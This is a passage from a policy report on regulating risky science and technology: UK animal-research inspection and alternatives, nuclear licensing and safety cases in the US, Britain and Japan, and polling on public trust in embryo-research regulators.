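The campaigners have a stronger case when they complain about the reliance on self-reporting. Egan's petition, *Launch a public inquiry into the regulation of animal experimentation*, adds that no breach of the Act has led to a fine or prosecution in ten years. The regulation unit regards self-reporting as a sign that an establishment takes the rules seriously, and it often will be. Heavy penalties might also discourage laboratories from reporting honest mistakes. But self-reports give no information about laboratories that don't report their breaches, and an audit that finds no breaches may have missed them.

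### What an undercover worker saw at Imperial College

One way to test inspection is to compare its findings with what an insider sees. In 2012 an investigator for the British Union for the Abolition of Vivisection (later Cruelty Free International) took a job in Imperial College London's animal laboratories. In April 2013 the group published its allegations, which included poor care, incompetent killing and breaches of licences.

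Imperial asked Steve Brown, a geneticist at the Medical Research Council, to lead an independent inquiry. His committee examined how the college ran its animal research, while the Home Office investigated the individual allegations. That December, the committee reported serious weaknesses in management, training, supervision and the local ethical review. The Home Office upheld only a few of the allegations.

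The Home Office's findings suggest that the campaigners overstated their case, although the department was partly investigating the results of its own supervision. Brown's findings are more worrying for the regulator. They concerned problems in how a large university ran its laboratories, which had developed over time but were exposed only by an inquiry that an undercover investigator prompted. An inspector who visits for a day, when staff are probably on their best behaviour, can miss problems that an employee would see on understaffed weekends.

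Going back to the old inspections would not be enough, because Imperial's failures happened under them. Today's audits at least cover management and supervision, where Brown found the trouble. More unannounced visits would help, as would making it safe for technicians to report what they see. The regulation unit can already carry out investigative audits after a tip-off, but it did only two in 2024.

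The Home Office planned to have more full-time inspectors by March 2026. In a Commons debate that February, an MP argued that this internal reform did not go far enough (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

### Replacing the animals

The law already forbids an experiment on animals if a satisfactory alternative exists, but this achieves little where nobody has developed one. In November 2025 the government's science department, DSIT, published *Replacing animals in science*, a strategy to produce more alternatives. It aims to end the use of animals "in all but exceptional circumstances", but sets no date. The government promised £30 million for a research hub and a national centre to check whether new methods are reliable enough for safety regulators. It also promised to improve, by the end of 2026, how the Home Office and others approve animal research.

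The strategy does set dates for particular tests. It aimed to replace the rabbit pyrogen test, which checks medicines for contaminants that cause fever, by the end of 2025, and skin and eye irritation tests by the end of 2026. The Alliance for Human Relevant Science (2025), which campaigns for alternatives, reports that the Home Office will issue no new licences for the forced swim test, in which researchers put a mouse or rat in water it cannot escape from, often to study depression. Existing licences will expire by 2028, according to the Alliance. The strategy also aims to cut certain drug studies on dogs and monkeys by at least 35 per cent by 2030.

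Some academics called the targets unrealistic and arbitrary, according to Times Higher Education's *Rapid reduction in animal tests 'push too hard', scientists warn*. Researchers have some reason to worry about losing animals too soon. According to the strategy itself, animals played a part in developing the breast cancer drug Herceptin, which began with a discovery in rat tumours, and current alternatives cannot reproduce a whole living body. But the earliest targets were not rash. Laboratories carried out no rabbit pyrogen tests in 2025, and no skin or eye irritation tests to meet UK requirements. Little of this was due to the strategy, which came out only in November.

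The dog and monkey target will be harder to meet. Experiments on dogs rose by 9 per cent in 2025, to 2,889, and those on monkeys by 15 per cent, to 2,236. The target covers only studies of how a drug moves through the body, so these totals do not directly measure progress towards it. Most of the experiments were done to satisfy safety regulators, and many regulators in Britain and abroad still ask for animal data. If the Home Office refused to license such tests before those regulators accepted an alternative, companies could move them to another country.

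## How do nuclear regulators decide what is safe enough?

The US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress split it in 1974. Combining the two jobs worked badly enough that nearly every country with nuclear power has since signed the Convention on Nuclear Safety, a treaty that requires its members to keep them separate. Britain and the United States have recently moved the two jobs closer together again, because both governments believe excessive caution has made nuclear power too slow and expensive to build.

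### One agency with two jobs

In 1957 the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) published a study of the worst accident it could imagine at a large reactor, which it estimated would kill up to 3,400 people. Companies were soon planning much bigger reactors, so in 1964 the AEC asked scientists at Brookhaven National Laboratory to update the figures. They estimated up to 45,000 deaths. The AEC did not make the new work public until 1973. The scientists had assumed that all the safety systems would fail at once and had not estimated how likely that was, so the AEC could reasonably fear that people would misread the number. But the AEC was also supposed to encourage the nuclear industry, and critics assumed that this was why it had withheld the work.

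A dispute over emergency cooling did more damage. If a large pipe bursts, a reactor needs a flood of water to stop its fuel from melting. In small-scale tests in Idaho around 1970, most of the water never reached the model core. The AEC held long public hearings on the problem from 1972, and some of its own experts testified that they had less confidence in the cooling systems than the agency did. The model core was only about nine inches high, so the tests were a poor guide to a real reactor. By then, though, outsiders could not tell the AEC's engineering judgements from its promotion of nuclear power, so even its true statements that a plant was safe carried little weight.

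After the split, the AEC's research and promotion went to an agency that soon became part of the Department of Energy. Most of the AEC's regulatory staff moved to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and kept their old habits.

### Checking a design against the rules

An American company traditionally needed a construction permit to build a reactor and then an operating licence to run it, so it could spend billions of dollars before it knew whether it would be allowed to run the plant. At Shoreham on Long Island, a utility spent more than $5 billion on a reactor that never sold any power, because the local and state governments refused to help plan an evacuation. Since 1989 the NRC has also offered a combined licence, which settles most of the questions before construction begins.

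NRC staff compare each design with detailed technical rules. One rule, which came out of the emergency cooling hearings, requires the metal tubes that hold the fuel to stay below 2,200°F (about 1,200°C) after a pipe break. Opponents of a plant can ask for a hearing. An independent panel of engineers, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, also gives the commissioners its opinion.

The NRC also keeps resident inspectors at nuclear power plants. It began the scheme in 1978 and later extended it to every plant, normally with at least two inspectors at each. They have an office on site and can enter the control room without notice. They must move on after seven years so that they do not become too friendly with the people they inspect. An inspector auditing a British animal laboratory, by contrast, usually stays for a day.

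With detailed rules, a company knows in advance what it has to do, and inspectors have less discretion. But such rules can fit new technology badly. A rule about the temperature of metal fuel tubes is no use for a reactor whose fuel is dissolved in molten salt, so its designer must ask for an exemption or wait for a new rule. Partly for this reason, the NRC is moving towards broader goals for advanced reactors, according to *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (Fingleton, 2025), a report for Britain's prime minister by John Fingleton, an economist and former head of the country's competition regulator.

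### Making the operator prove it

Britain has long relied on broad goals. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) attaches 36 standard conditions to each site licence, and many simply require the operator to make "adequate arrangements" for things such as maintenance or emergencies. One condition requires a safety case, an idea some AI developers have since borrowed.

In its safety case, an operator might claim that the fuel will stay under water if a pipe bursts. It could argue that the plant has two emergency pumps with separate power supplies, and that either pump is enough. The evidence would include test results, maintenance records and calculations of how often such pumps fail. An inspector can then look for anything that might disable both pumps at once, such as a flood in the room they share. The operator has to keep the case up to date for as long as the plant exists, and remains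 responsible for safety even after ONR has accepted the case.

People who write a safety case may miss dangers because they already know what conclusion they want. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all fourteen people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the inquiry, found that the aircraft's recent safety case had missed the dangers that caused the fire, largely because its writers had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe. A safety case therefore needs capable reviewers who try to find its flaws. Fingleton adds that nuclear safety cases have become long and repetitive because operators write them to please the regulator, when they should write them for the people who run the plant.

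### As low as reasonably practicable

British law requires employers to reduce risks to a level that is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). The usual legal test comes from a 1949 case about a miner who died when an underground roadway collapsed. An employer must take a safety measure unless the money, time or trouble involved would be grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. The Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, gives two easy examples in *ALARP "at a glance"*. Spending £1 million to prevent five bruised knees would be grossly disproportionate, but spending it to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people would not.

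Regulators also use limits on the risk to any one person, such as those in ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), a draft on which ONR is consulting.

| Region | Worker's annual risk of death | Public's annual risk of death | How ONR responds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 | Above 1 in 10,000 | Presses for urgent action and considers closing the plant |
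| Tolerable | Between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in a million | Between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million | Asks whether the operator could reasonably do more |
| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in a million | Below 1 in a million | Does not usually seek improvements, though the legal duty remains |

Suppose a plant has a 1 in 20,000 chance each year of a cooling failure that releases radiation, and the release would have a 1 in 5 chance of killing the nearest neighbour. That neighbour's annual risk of being killed by such a failure is 1/20,000 × 1/5, or 1 in 100,000. This is in the tolerable region, so the operator has to consider what else it could do to reduce the risk.

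Suppose an extra pump would cut the chance of the accident from 5 in 100,000 a year to 1 in 100,000. If the deaths, evacuation and clean-up would cost £2 billion, the pump would prevent £80,000 of expected harm a year (4/100,000 × £2 billion). Over the plant's remaining 40 years that comes to £3.2 million, without discounting future harm.

The operator may have to spend more than £3.2 million, because it can refuse only if the cost is grossly disproportionate. Whether it can afford the pump makes no difference. No court has put a number on "grossly disproportionate". ONR's *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP* repeats a suggestion that a former head of HSE made at a public inquiry in the 1980s, which was to multiply by about two when the risk to the public is low and by about ten when it is higher. The operator would then have to buy the pump at £5 million and could refuse it at £50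 million. At £20 million, the answer would depend on which multiplier the inspector thought was right.

The arithmetic also depends on the chance of an accident, which nobody can observe directly. No plant will run for 20,000 years, so engineers estimate it by combining the failure rates of valves, pumps and people. If they have missed something and the true chance is 1 in 2,000, the neighbour's risk is 1 in 10,000, at the edge of the unacceptable region. This is one reason ONR treats cost–benefit sums as a supplement to engineering arguments. ONR also applies a stricter standard to disasters, and considers an accident that could kill a hundred people or more unacceptable if its chance is above 1 in 100,000 a year.

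### What Three Mile Island revealed

On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island power station in Pennsylvania, letting cooling water escape. A light on the control panel showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, so the operators believed it was shut. They thought the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency supply. About half the core melted. The containment building held, and very little radiation reached the public.

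Eighteen months earlier the same type of valve had stuck at a plant in Ohio, and the operators there had made the same mistake. That reactor was running at low power and was not damaged. Engineers at the manufacturer and at the NRC saw the danger, but nobody warned the operators in Pennsylvania.

President Carter appointed a commission of inquiry under John Kemeny, a mathematician and the president of Dartmouth College. That October, the commission reported that the NRC had concentrated on equipment and on spectacular failures, such as the largest pipes bursting, and had paid too little attention to small faults and to the people in the control room. The rulebook had become so thick that companies confused obeying it with being safe. The commission also thought that the NRC had sometimes put the industry's convenience first, and that some of the AEC's enthusiasm for promoting nuclear power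 had remained after the split.

So creating an agency with a purely regulatory mandate had not produced an independent regulator within five years. The Kemeny commission wanted to replace the five commissioners with a single administrator. Carter kept them but gave the chairman more power. The industry set up its own body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, to inspect plants and pass on warnings like the one from Ohio. Companies had good reason to cooperate, since an accident at one plant would hurt them all.

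### Capture at Fukushima

On 11 March 2011, an earthquake sent a tsunami about 14 metres high into Japan's Fukushima Daiichi power station, whose defences were designed for a wave of less than six metres. The water disabled the emergency generators, and three reactors melted down. Well over 100,000 people had to leave their homes.

The Japanese parliament set up an independent commission under Kiyoshi Kurokawa, a doctor and former science adviser to the cabinet. In July 2012 the commission called the Fukushima accident a man-made disaster and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO, the company that ran the plant. The nuclear safety agency belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power, and its officials could expect to move between the two. TEPCO also knew far more about reactors than those officials did.

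The agency and TEPCO had both known since 2006 that a large enough tsunami could cut off all power at Fukushima, but the agency did not make the company act. Regulators also told operators that they need not plan for a long loss of power, and then asked them to write the justification. Kurokawa's commission found that both sides feared new safety rules, because a tighter standard might have suggested that the old one was inadequate and helped people who were suing to close the plants. Both had also promised the public that the reactors were completely safe, which made it awkward to introduce improvements.

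Regulatory capture explains only part of the Fukushima Daiichi accident. The Onagawa power station had the same regulator, was closer to the epicentre and faced a wave of similar height, but it shut down safely, largely because the company that built it had chosen much higher ground. A careful operator can make up for a weak regulator, but people who live near a plant cannot count on its operator being careful. In 2012 Japan set up the Nuclear Regulation Authority, outside the ministry that promotes the industry.

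### Did licensing strangle nuclear power?

*Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Federal Register, 2025), an executive order by President Trump, states that the United States authorised 133 reactors between 1954 and 1978 that were later completed, but that only two of those authorised since then have entered commercial operation. The president blamed the NRC, which he said tried to protect people from the remotest risks and charged applicants by the hour.

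The timing of the collapse doesn't fit this explanation well. American utilities ordered about forty reactors in 1973 but only two in 1978, the year before Three Mile Island. The oil crisis had slowed the growth in demand for electricity, and high interest rates made it expensive to finance projects that took ten years to build. Regulation was also getting stricter in those years, so it probably contributed, but nobody can cleanly separate its effect from those of the other causes.

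More recent history also weakens the critics' case. Between 2012 and 2018 the NRC licensed fourteen large reactors, but companies finished only two, at Vogtle in Georgia, for more than $30 billion, over twice the original estimate. The builders had started with an incomplete design and badly made components, and their main contractor went bankrupt. The owners of a two-reactor sister project in South Carolina abandoned it after spending about $9 billion. The companies behind the other ten never seriously began construction, mostly because natural gas had become cheap.

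NuScale, a company that designs small reactors, says it spent over $500 million preparing to have its design certified. The design was approved, but customers abandoned the company's first project in 2023 because the expected price of the electricity had risen by more than half. Regulation can also add to costs outside licensing, when stricter rules force changes to a plant that is already half built, which is the most expensive time to make them.

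In *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (2020), Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues at MIT tried to separate these causes and found that over half of the rise in American costs between 1976 and 1987 came from "soft" items such as engineering services and the supervision of workers. Some of these soft costs may be due to regulation, since every weld has to be documented and checked. The cost of containment buildings more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, only partly because of safety rules. International comparisons help a little. In *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors* (2016), Jessica Lovering and colleagues found that costs rose far less steeply in France than in America, and fell in South Korea. Both countries also had safety regulators, but they built the same few designs again and again, which kept costs down and gave regulators fewer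 new designs to check.

Fingleton calls Britain the most expensive place in the world to build nuclear projects. In its interim report, his taskforce said that some countries build for about half the price and attributed this mainly to better regulation, according to the law firm CMS's summary, *Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce publishes Interim Report on UK nuclear regulatory system*. One of his examples is a Japanese-designed reactor with its spent fuel pool high up in the building, as is normal for its type. Some ONR inspectors objected because operators at Britain's newest plant may not lift fuel more than 30 centimetres. One alternative would have needed a 230-metre ramp. ONR eventually accepted the original design, after a good deal of time and money had been spent. The design also gained expensive air filters that would reduce the radiation dose by about one ten-thousandth of the legal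 limit.

These are good examples of waste, but Hitachi had approval for that design by the end of 2017 and gave up the project because it could not get a satisfactory financial deal. Fingleton also blames the companies. Many have little competition and can pass their costs on, so they have little reason to argue with an inspector. One told his taskforce that it had not tried a cheaper modular building method because the regulator would not have liked it, but ONR said that nobody had asked. Managers at the Atomic Weapons Establishment did push back over earthquake protection for a new building, which saved about £94 million and nine months.

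Defenders of strict licensing reply that accidents cost more. Japan's government now estimates that Fukushima will cost ¥23.4 trillion, roughly $150 billion, which is four or five times the cost of Vogtle. The government had to rescue TEPCO because no utility could pay that much. Operators therefore don't bear the full cost of a disaster and will tend to spend too little on preventing one. This is a strong argument for a powerful regulator, but it cannot justify every precaution. Higher flood defences or better-placed generators might have prevented the Fukushima disaster, but filters that remove a trivial dose of radiation would not have.

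Too much caution can kill people as well. After the accident, Japan closed its other reactors and burned more imported fuel, which raised electricity prices. In *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (2019), Matthew Neidell and two other economists estimated that the higher prices led people to heat their homes less, and that this caused more deaths than the accident did. People readily blame regulators for an accident but rarely for deaths in cold houses, so regulators will tend to err towards caution if left alone.

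Licensing has probably made nuclear power more expensive, especially in Britain, but the evidence does not show that it was the main cause of the industry's decline in America. Slow growth in demand, cheap gas and poor construction management explain much of that decline.

### Washington changes the regulator

Congress acted on these complaints in the bipartisan ADVANCE Act of 2024, which requires the NRC to license reactors efficiently and not to "unnecessarily limit" the benefits of nuclear power. The commission now has to consider the good that reactors do as well as the harm, but this does not bring back the AEC, since the NRC does not fund or sell reactors.

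Trump's order of May 2025 went much further. It gave the NRC at most 18 months to decide on a new reactor, with a cap on fees to enforce the deadline. It also called for staff cuts, a smaller safety advisory committee and, by late November 2026, a complete revision of the commission's rules.

The next month Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, a Democratic commissioner who had chaired the NRC under President Biden. The 1974 Act lists inefficiency, neglect of duty and malfeasance as grounds for removing a commissioner, and the White House cited none of them. Presidents had always been able to choose commissioners who shared their views, but a commissioner who can be dismissed at any moment also has a reason to avoid decisions the president would dislike. Even if the remaining members judge every application honestly, outsiders will find it hard to be sure, as they did with the AEC.

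New rules have followed the order quickly. *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul, Bundling Decades of Modernization Into One* (Patel, 2026) describes a 553-page proposal from July, and the NRC proposed another broad overhaul in September. On 22 October it finalised its first major change to reactor regulation under the order, which lets companies support their applications with data from demonstration reactors overseen by the energy and defence departments. Applicants must still meet all the NRC's requirements and identify how their reactor differs from the demonstration, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing Using DOE and DOW Reactor Test* (2026), which carries the NRC's announcement.

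This is sensible within limits, because it would be foolish to ignore a working reactor. Trump's order had gone further, telling the NRC not to revisit risks that the other departments had already addressed. The Department of Energy promotes nuclear power, so if the NRC accepted its safety findings without review, much of the 1974 separation between promotion and regulation would disappear. The final rule leaves the NRC free to make its own assessment, though staff working to a deadline may be reluctant to reopen a question.

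A week later the NRC finalised new hearing procedures, which should settle most disputes over licences in about a year and the simplest in six months. In November it narrowed the work of its safety advisory committee to new designs and important safety questions, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026). The committee's chairman, Greg Halnon, supported the change. The Three Mile Island accident is a reason for some caution about narrowing the committee's work, because it began with a familiar reactor and an ordinary valve.

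### How low should radiation go?

The most disputed proposal concerns everyday radiation. American plants must keep doses below a fixed limit and then reduce them further, to a level "as low as reasonably achievable", or ALARA. This rule is based on the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that any dose carries some risk of cancer, in proportion to its size. *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?* (Pappas, 2026) explains that at low doses scientists struggle to tell whether radiation or something else caused a cancer. Trump's order called the model unsound. International radiation experts still regard it as the best available basis for policy, though they admit it is uncertain at very low doses.

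In July 2026 the NRC proposed to drop ALARA, keep the dose limits, and require more protection for workers as their doses rise. Its chairman, Ho Nieh, said the change was "just removing the ambiguity" and expected little change at existing plants, according to *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation* (McDermott, 2026). The proposal was still pending in late August, when Brumfiel (2026) reported on it in *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule*.

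How much dropping ALARA matters depends on how close doses come to the limit. Under the no-threshold model, each millisievert adds about 5 in 100,000 to a person's chance of dying of cancer. The American limit for the public is 1 millisievert a year, so a neighbour who received that much would run an extra risk of 1 in 20,000 for each year of exposure, fifty times the level that British regulators call broadly acceptable. Neighbours of nuclear plants now receive far less than the limit. If operators carry on as they do today, dropping ALARA will neither do much harm nor save them much money.

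### Britain rewrites its limits

British regulators may have gone too far in the other direction. ONR divided its one-in-a-million figure by the risk per millisievert to get its dose objective for a plant's neighbours, 0.02 millisieverts a year. People in Britain receive an average of 2.7 millisieverts a year, mostly from natural sources and medical scans, and a transatlantic flight adds about 0.08. In 2006 the regulator lowered some of its targets because doses in the industry had fallen, although its estimates of the risk had hardly changed. Fingleton calls this a ratchet, because the standard tightens when operators do better than it requires.

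In its 2026 draft, ONR tries to stop this by renaming the "basic safety objectives" "regulatory focus levels" and telling inspectors not to seek improvements below them or treat them as targets. The draft keeps the figure of one in a million. In its 2025 reply to the taskforce, ONR also agreed that a healthy system needs challenge, and said it was looking for ways to reassure operators that arguing with an inspector would not count against them.

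Fingleton wants to replace the test of gross disproportion with one of plain proportionality. In the example of the pump, this would presumably lower the most the operator had to spend towards £3.2 million. He also wants ministers to define how much risk is tolerable. By his figures, one of the new reactors at Hinkley Point could save 4.8 million tonnes of carbon a year by replacing gas, but ONR believes it has no legal authority to take this into account. Engineers can estimate a reactor's risk, but they have no special standing to decide how much risk the country should accept for cleaner power. Ministers at least have to answer for that decision in Parliament.

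The UK Government accepted all 47 of his recommendations in principle. A ministerial statement reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2026) lists a panel of independent experts to review the tolerability of risk and a new commission to settle questions that involve several regulators. Ministers expect to finish by the end of 2027, according to NEI Magazine's *UK overhauls nuclear regulation*.

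On 1 August 2026 the government also moved ONR from the Department for Work and Pensions, which has no stake in nuclear power, to the energy department, as ONR's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025/26* (2026) records. Fingleton had made no recommendation on this. Some people told his taskforce that the old arrangement was an anomaly, while others worried that ONR would be less independent under a department that promotes the industry. The ministers who sponsor ONR now want nuclear power stations built, but ONR remains a separate statutory body and still decides who gets a licence, so it is much better protected than Japan's old safety agency was.

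## Did licensing earn public trust?

Admirers of the HFEA credit it with making the British public comfortable with embryo research. Most polls measure only approval of the research, which is easy to confuse with trust in the regulator. A Catholic who wants all embryo research banned may still believe that HFEA inspectors do their job honestly, and a keen supporter of the research may think the HFEA is a waste of money.

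There is fairly good evidence that people prefer an independent regulator to self-regulation by scientists. The evidence that licensing caused the public calm in Britain is much weaker, partly because public opinion looks similar in countries that never had anything like the HFEA.

### Embryo research in four countries

In February 2026 Ipsos surveyed 8,688 people aged 16 to 75 online in the UK, the Netherlands, Spain and Italy, and asked whether they supported using human embryos in research to understand congenital disease and develop treatments for it. The results appear in Progress Educational Trust's *Fertility, Embryo Research and Genome Editing* (2026).

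| Country | National law on embryo research | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | Permits it up to 14 days | 45% | 21% |
| Netherlands | Permits it up to 14 days | 48% | 24% |
| Spain | Permits it up to 14 days | 48% | 15% |
| Italy | Prohibits it | 41% | 21% |

Support in Italy is only four points lower than in Britain, even though Italian law forbids the research. With over 2,000 people in each sample, the gap is probably real, but it is small for two countries with opposite laws. The question mentioned treatments for disease, which probably raised support everywhere but should not have affected the comparison much. British support had risen slightly from 41 per cent in 2022.

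Ipsos also asked about the fourteen-day limit, but only among people who supported embryo research or were neutral. In Britain 56 per cent of them thought the limit about right, the same as in 2022, which is about 37 per cent of everyone surveyed there. Half of the Italians who were asked gave the same answer, though Italy does not use the limit. Long experience of the HFEA cannot explain the Italian answers. Perhaps fourteen days sounds reasonable when a pollster describes it, or perhaps many people assume that an existing rule has a good reason behind it.

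None of the survey's questions about embryos asked whether people trusted the regulator.

### A little-known regulator

A public dialogue can explore people's views in more depth than a poll, because a small group hears from specialists and discusses the subject over several sessions. Hopkins Van Mil's *Public dialogue on research involving early human embryos* (2023) describes one with 70 people from across the UK. The Human Developmental Biology Initiative, a research programme whose scientists study early embryos, paid for the dialogue jointly with Sciencewise, a publicly funded programme that supports such dialogues.

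At the start, 52 of the 70 participants had not heard of the fourteen-day rule and 41 had not heard of the 1990 Act, though both had been in force for over thirty years. Thirty-eight supported embryo research, 15 opposed it and 17 did neither. The organisers had deliberately recruited people with different views and levels of awareness, so these numbers are not estimates for the whole country.

A representative of the HFEA then explained how it licenses and inspects laboratories. Most participants came away highly confident in the system. They particularly liked the inspections and the HFEA's independence from government. Many were willing to accept a longer limit if regulation stayed strict, though they disagreed about whether to add three or four days or go straight to 28 days.

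Participants' confidence is evidence of trust in the regulator, but it came from hearing the regulator describe itself. They also watched films that included opponents of the research, which added some balance. But the exercise doesn't show how they would have reacted to a critic of the HFEA given equal time, or to an equally polished account of a voluntary code. Some participants were less impressed because they thought the law was out of date, or worried that lay members of research ethics committees might serve so long that they grew too close to the researchers.

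The Nuffield Council on Bioethics held a larger dialogue in 2025–26, before recommending a 30-day limit. According to Sciencewise's *14-day Rule for Human Embryo Research* (2025), 129 people from 21 groups took part in community discussions, many of them from groups that researchers seldom reach. About 100 others, broadly reflecting the UK population, attended a citizens' summit of six sessions in February and March 2026. The Council's *14-Day Rule Public Dialogue Oversight Group Minutes* mention 95 participants from KnowledgePanel, an Ipsos survey panel. Recruiting from a panel is a better way to find ordinary people than asking for volunteers, who tend to have strong views.

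The summit discussed whether to keep the limit, move it, or decide each project on its merits. Participants did not vote, so there is no percentage for or against 30 days. Most participants wanted some fixed limit in law, and they agreed that any future system needed strong oversight, openness and a diverse group of decision-makers. They also insisted that research should stop before an embryo could feel pain. These views about what a good regulator would look like fit the HFEA fairly well, but a participant could hold all of them and still think the HFEA falls short.

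### Independent regulators or self-regulation

The most direct evidence on trust comes from interviews. *How do we know it's not been done yet?!* (Bates, Faulkner and colleagues, 2010) examines how trust in stem cell research relates to its regulation, and distinguishes trust in individual scientists, in institutions and in the wider setting in which scientists work. In Jackson's summary of the findings, members of the public often doubted that anyone could be sure unethical work was not already happening somewhere. They had more faith in independent regulators such as the HFEA to prevent it than in self-regulation or peer review.

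Jackson, a lawyer and former deputy chair of the HFEA, suggests that independent regulation may therefore promote trust whatever limits the law sets. This is plausible, because someone who suspects scientists of cutting corners will not be reassured that other scientists have checked their work. But people can prefer the HFEA to self-regulation without trusting it very much, and those who expressed doubts to Bates and colleagues lived in a country where embryo research without a licence was already a crime.

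People can also trust a regulator without feeling that they had a say. In comments on the Nuffield report collected by the Science Media Centre, Norah Fogarty cites a 2025 survey by UKRI, the main public funder of British research. Only 12 per cent of respondents felt that the public were involved in decisions about science and technology. The question covered all of science, so the result is weak evidence about the HFEA in particular.

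If most people have barely heard of the HFEA, they cannot have been trusting it, and their calm could be inattention. But their calm may well depend on the trust of people who do know about the HFEA, such as journalists, doctors, patients and MPs. If those people saw no scandal, everyone else heard nothing to worry about. The HFEA's real audience would then be a few thousand attentive people, whom national polls hardly reach.

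### What people accept about animal research

Ipsos, formerly MORI, has polled the British public about animal research for successive governments since 1999. In 2018 it interviewed about a thousand adults face to face. About two-thirds could accept the use of animals for medical research where there was no alternative, much the same as in 2014 and 2016. Around a quarter wanted the government to ban all animal research.

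The Home Office is responsible for enforcing the "no alternative" condition. People who agree with the statement accept research that meets this condition, but they may or may not believe that the Home Office enforces it. In the same surveys, about two in five people described organisations that experiment on animals as secretive, which suggests some distrust of the laboratories themselves.

Small changes in wording can change these figures a lot. In 1999 *New Scientist* had MORI ask about 2,000 adults whether scientists should be allowed to experiment on live animals. Half were asked only that question, and 24 per cent said yes. The other half were first told that scientists were developing treatments for diseases such as leukaemia and believed that animal experiments speeded up progress, and 45 per cent said yes. Both halves lived under the same licensing system, yet an extra sentence or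 two raised support by 21 points, five times the gap between Britain and Italy on embryo research.

### Nuclear power before and after accidents

CBS News and the *New York Times* asked national samples of Americans, usually about a thousand adults, whether they approved of building more nuclear plants. In 1977, 69 per cent approved. Approval fell to 46 per cent just after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, and to 34 per cent after Chernobyl in 1986. It had recovered to 57 per cent by 2008, but CBS found 43 per cent approval in the days after the Fukushima accident in March 2011.

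The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licensed plants throughout this period, but its licences evidently did not protect the industry from losing support when a plant failed. Chernobyl also reduced support for the American industry, even though the NRC had no power over Soviet reactors.

Gallup asks a milder question, whether people favour nuclear energy as one way of providing electricity. It found 57 per cent in favour in early March 2011, days before Fukushima, and 57 per cent again a year later. Support fell to 44 per cent in 2016, when fuel was cheap and there had been no new accident, and reached 61 per cent in 2025. So approval can move by more than ten points for reasons unrelated to the regulator.

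British support for new nuclear plants recovered quickly after Fukushima, rising from 36 per cent in June 2011 to 50 per cent that December in polls by Ipsos MORI for the Nuclear Industry Association. In *Public perceptions of climate change and energy futures before and after the Fukushima accident* (2013), Wouter Poortinga and colleagues compared surveys from Britain and Japan. They found that British attitudes had stayed stable, while the Japanese had lost trust in nuclear safety and its regulation.

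This is one of the few studies to cover regulation as well as approval, and it shows how trust can be lost. The Japanese had good reason to blame their regulator, which had failed to act on a danger it knew about. The British may have stayed calm because they trusted their own inspectors, or because they live far from Fukushima, in a country with few serious earthquakes.

### America restricts the money

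The United States, by comparison, has no national licensing of embryo research. Since 1996 Congress has attached a clause to the annual health budget that bars federal funding for research in which embryos are destroyed, but the clause does not restrict private funding. Matthews, Iltis and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking Human Embryo Research Policies*, point out that no federal authority oversees the privately funded work, except where the Food and Drug Administration reviews research intended for treatments. Federal law does not even require review by a local committee, though some states have their own rules.

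The research went ahead anyway. James Thomson of the University of Wisconsin grew the first human embryonic stem cells in 1998, using company money and a laboratory separate from his federally funded work. In 2017 a team in Oregon used CRISPR to correct a disease-causing gene in human embryos. The team needed approval only from its own university's committees, whereas Kathy Niakan had needed a national licence for her editing experiments.

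Embryos caused far more political conflict in the United States. In 2001 President Bush limited federal funding for embryonic stem cell research to cell lines that already existed, and he twice vetoed bills to relax the rule. Californians voted in 2004 to spend $3 billion of state money on stem cell research. After President Obama loosened the federal rule, a judge briefly halted federal funding in 2010. In February 2024 Alabama's Supreme Court held that frozen embryos counted as children under the state's wrongful death law, and several clinics stopped offering IVF until the legislature gave them legal protection a few weeks later.

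Yet Gallup found that the share of Americans who considered medical research with stem cells from human embryos morally acceptable rose from 52 per cent in 2002 to 65 per cent in 2014. Approval can evidently rise during a long political fight and without a licensing body.

American scientists also kept to the fourteen-day limit. A team in New York grew embryos almost to the limit in 2016 and stopped, although no federal law required it to. Matthews and colleagues observe that scientists appear to respect the limit whatever the law in their country. They had given up little by respecting it so far, and researchers who broke it would have risked a scandal and perhaps their chances of publication. British law may have helped make fourteen days the international norm. Still, American researchers' compliance weakens the case for crediting the HFEA with British researchers' compliance.

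The Americans had also consulted the public. A federal advisory board held eleven hearings in nine cities and reviewed more than 2,000 documents from the public before it proposed the fourteen-day limit in 1979.

### Germany forbids it, then licenses the cells

Germany passed its Embryo Protection Act in December 1990, six weeks after Britain's Act became law. The German law made it a crime, punishable by up to three years in prison, to use an embryo for any purpose other than preserving it. The memory of Nazi medicine made many Germans wary of any research that treats human life as material, and this wariness extended well beyond the churches.

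Germany's ban on embryo research has lasted as long as Britain's licensing system, but German scientists still wanted to work with stem cells that foreign laboratories had taken from embryos. In 2002, after a long debate, the Bundestag banned imports of these cells except for important research, and only if the cells came from lines created before 2002. In 2008 it moved the cutoff to May 2007 so that scientists could use newer cells.

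To import the cells, a scientist needs a permit from the Robert Koch Institute, a federal health agency, which first consults an ethics commission. The institute has granted well over a hundred permits. Germany therefore has a standing licensing body for cells but not for embryos. Critics on both sides complain that Germany benefits from the destruction of embryos abroad, which it would punish at home. In 2021 the national academy of sciences called for relaxing the ban on embryo research.

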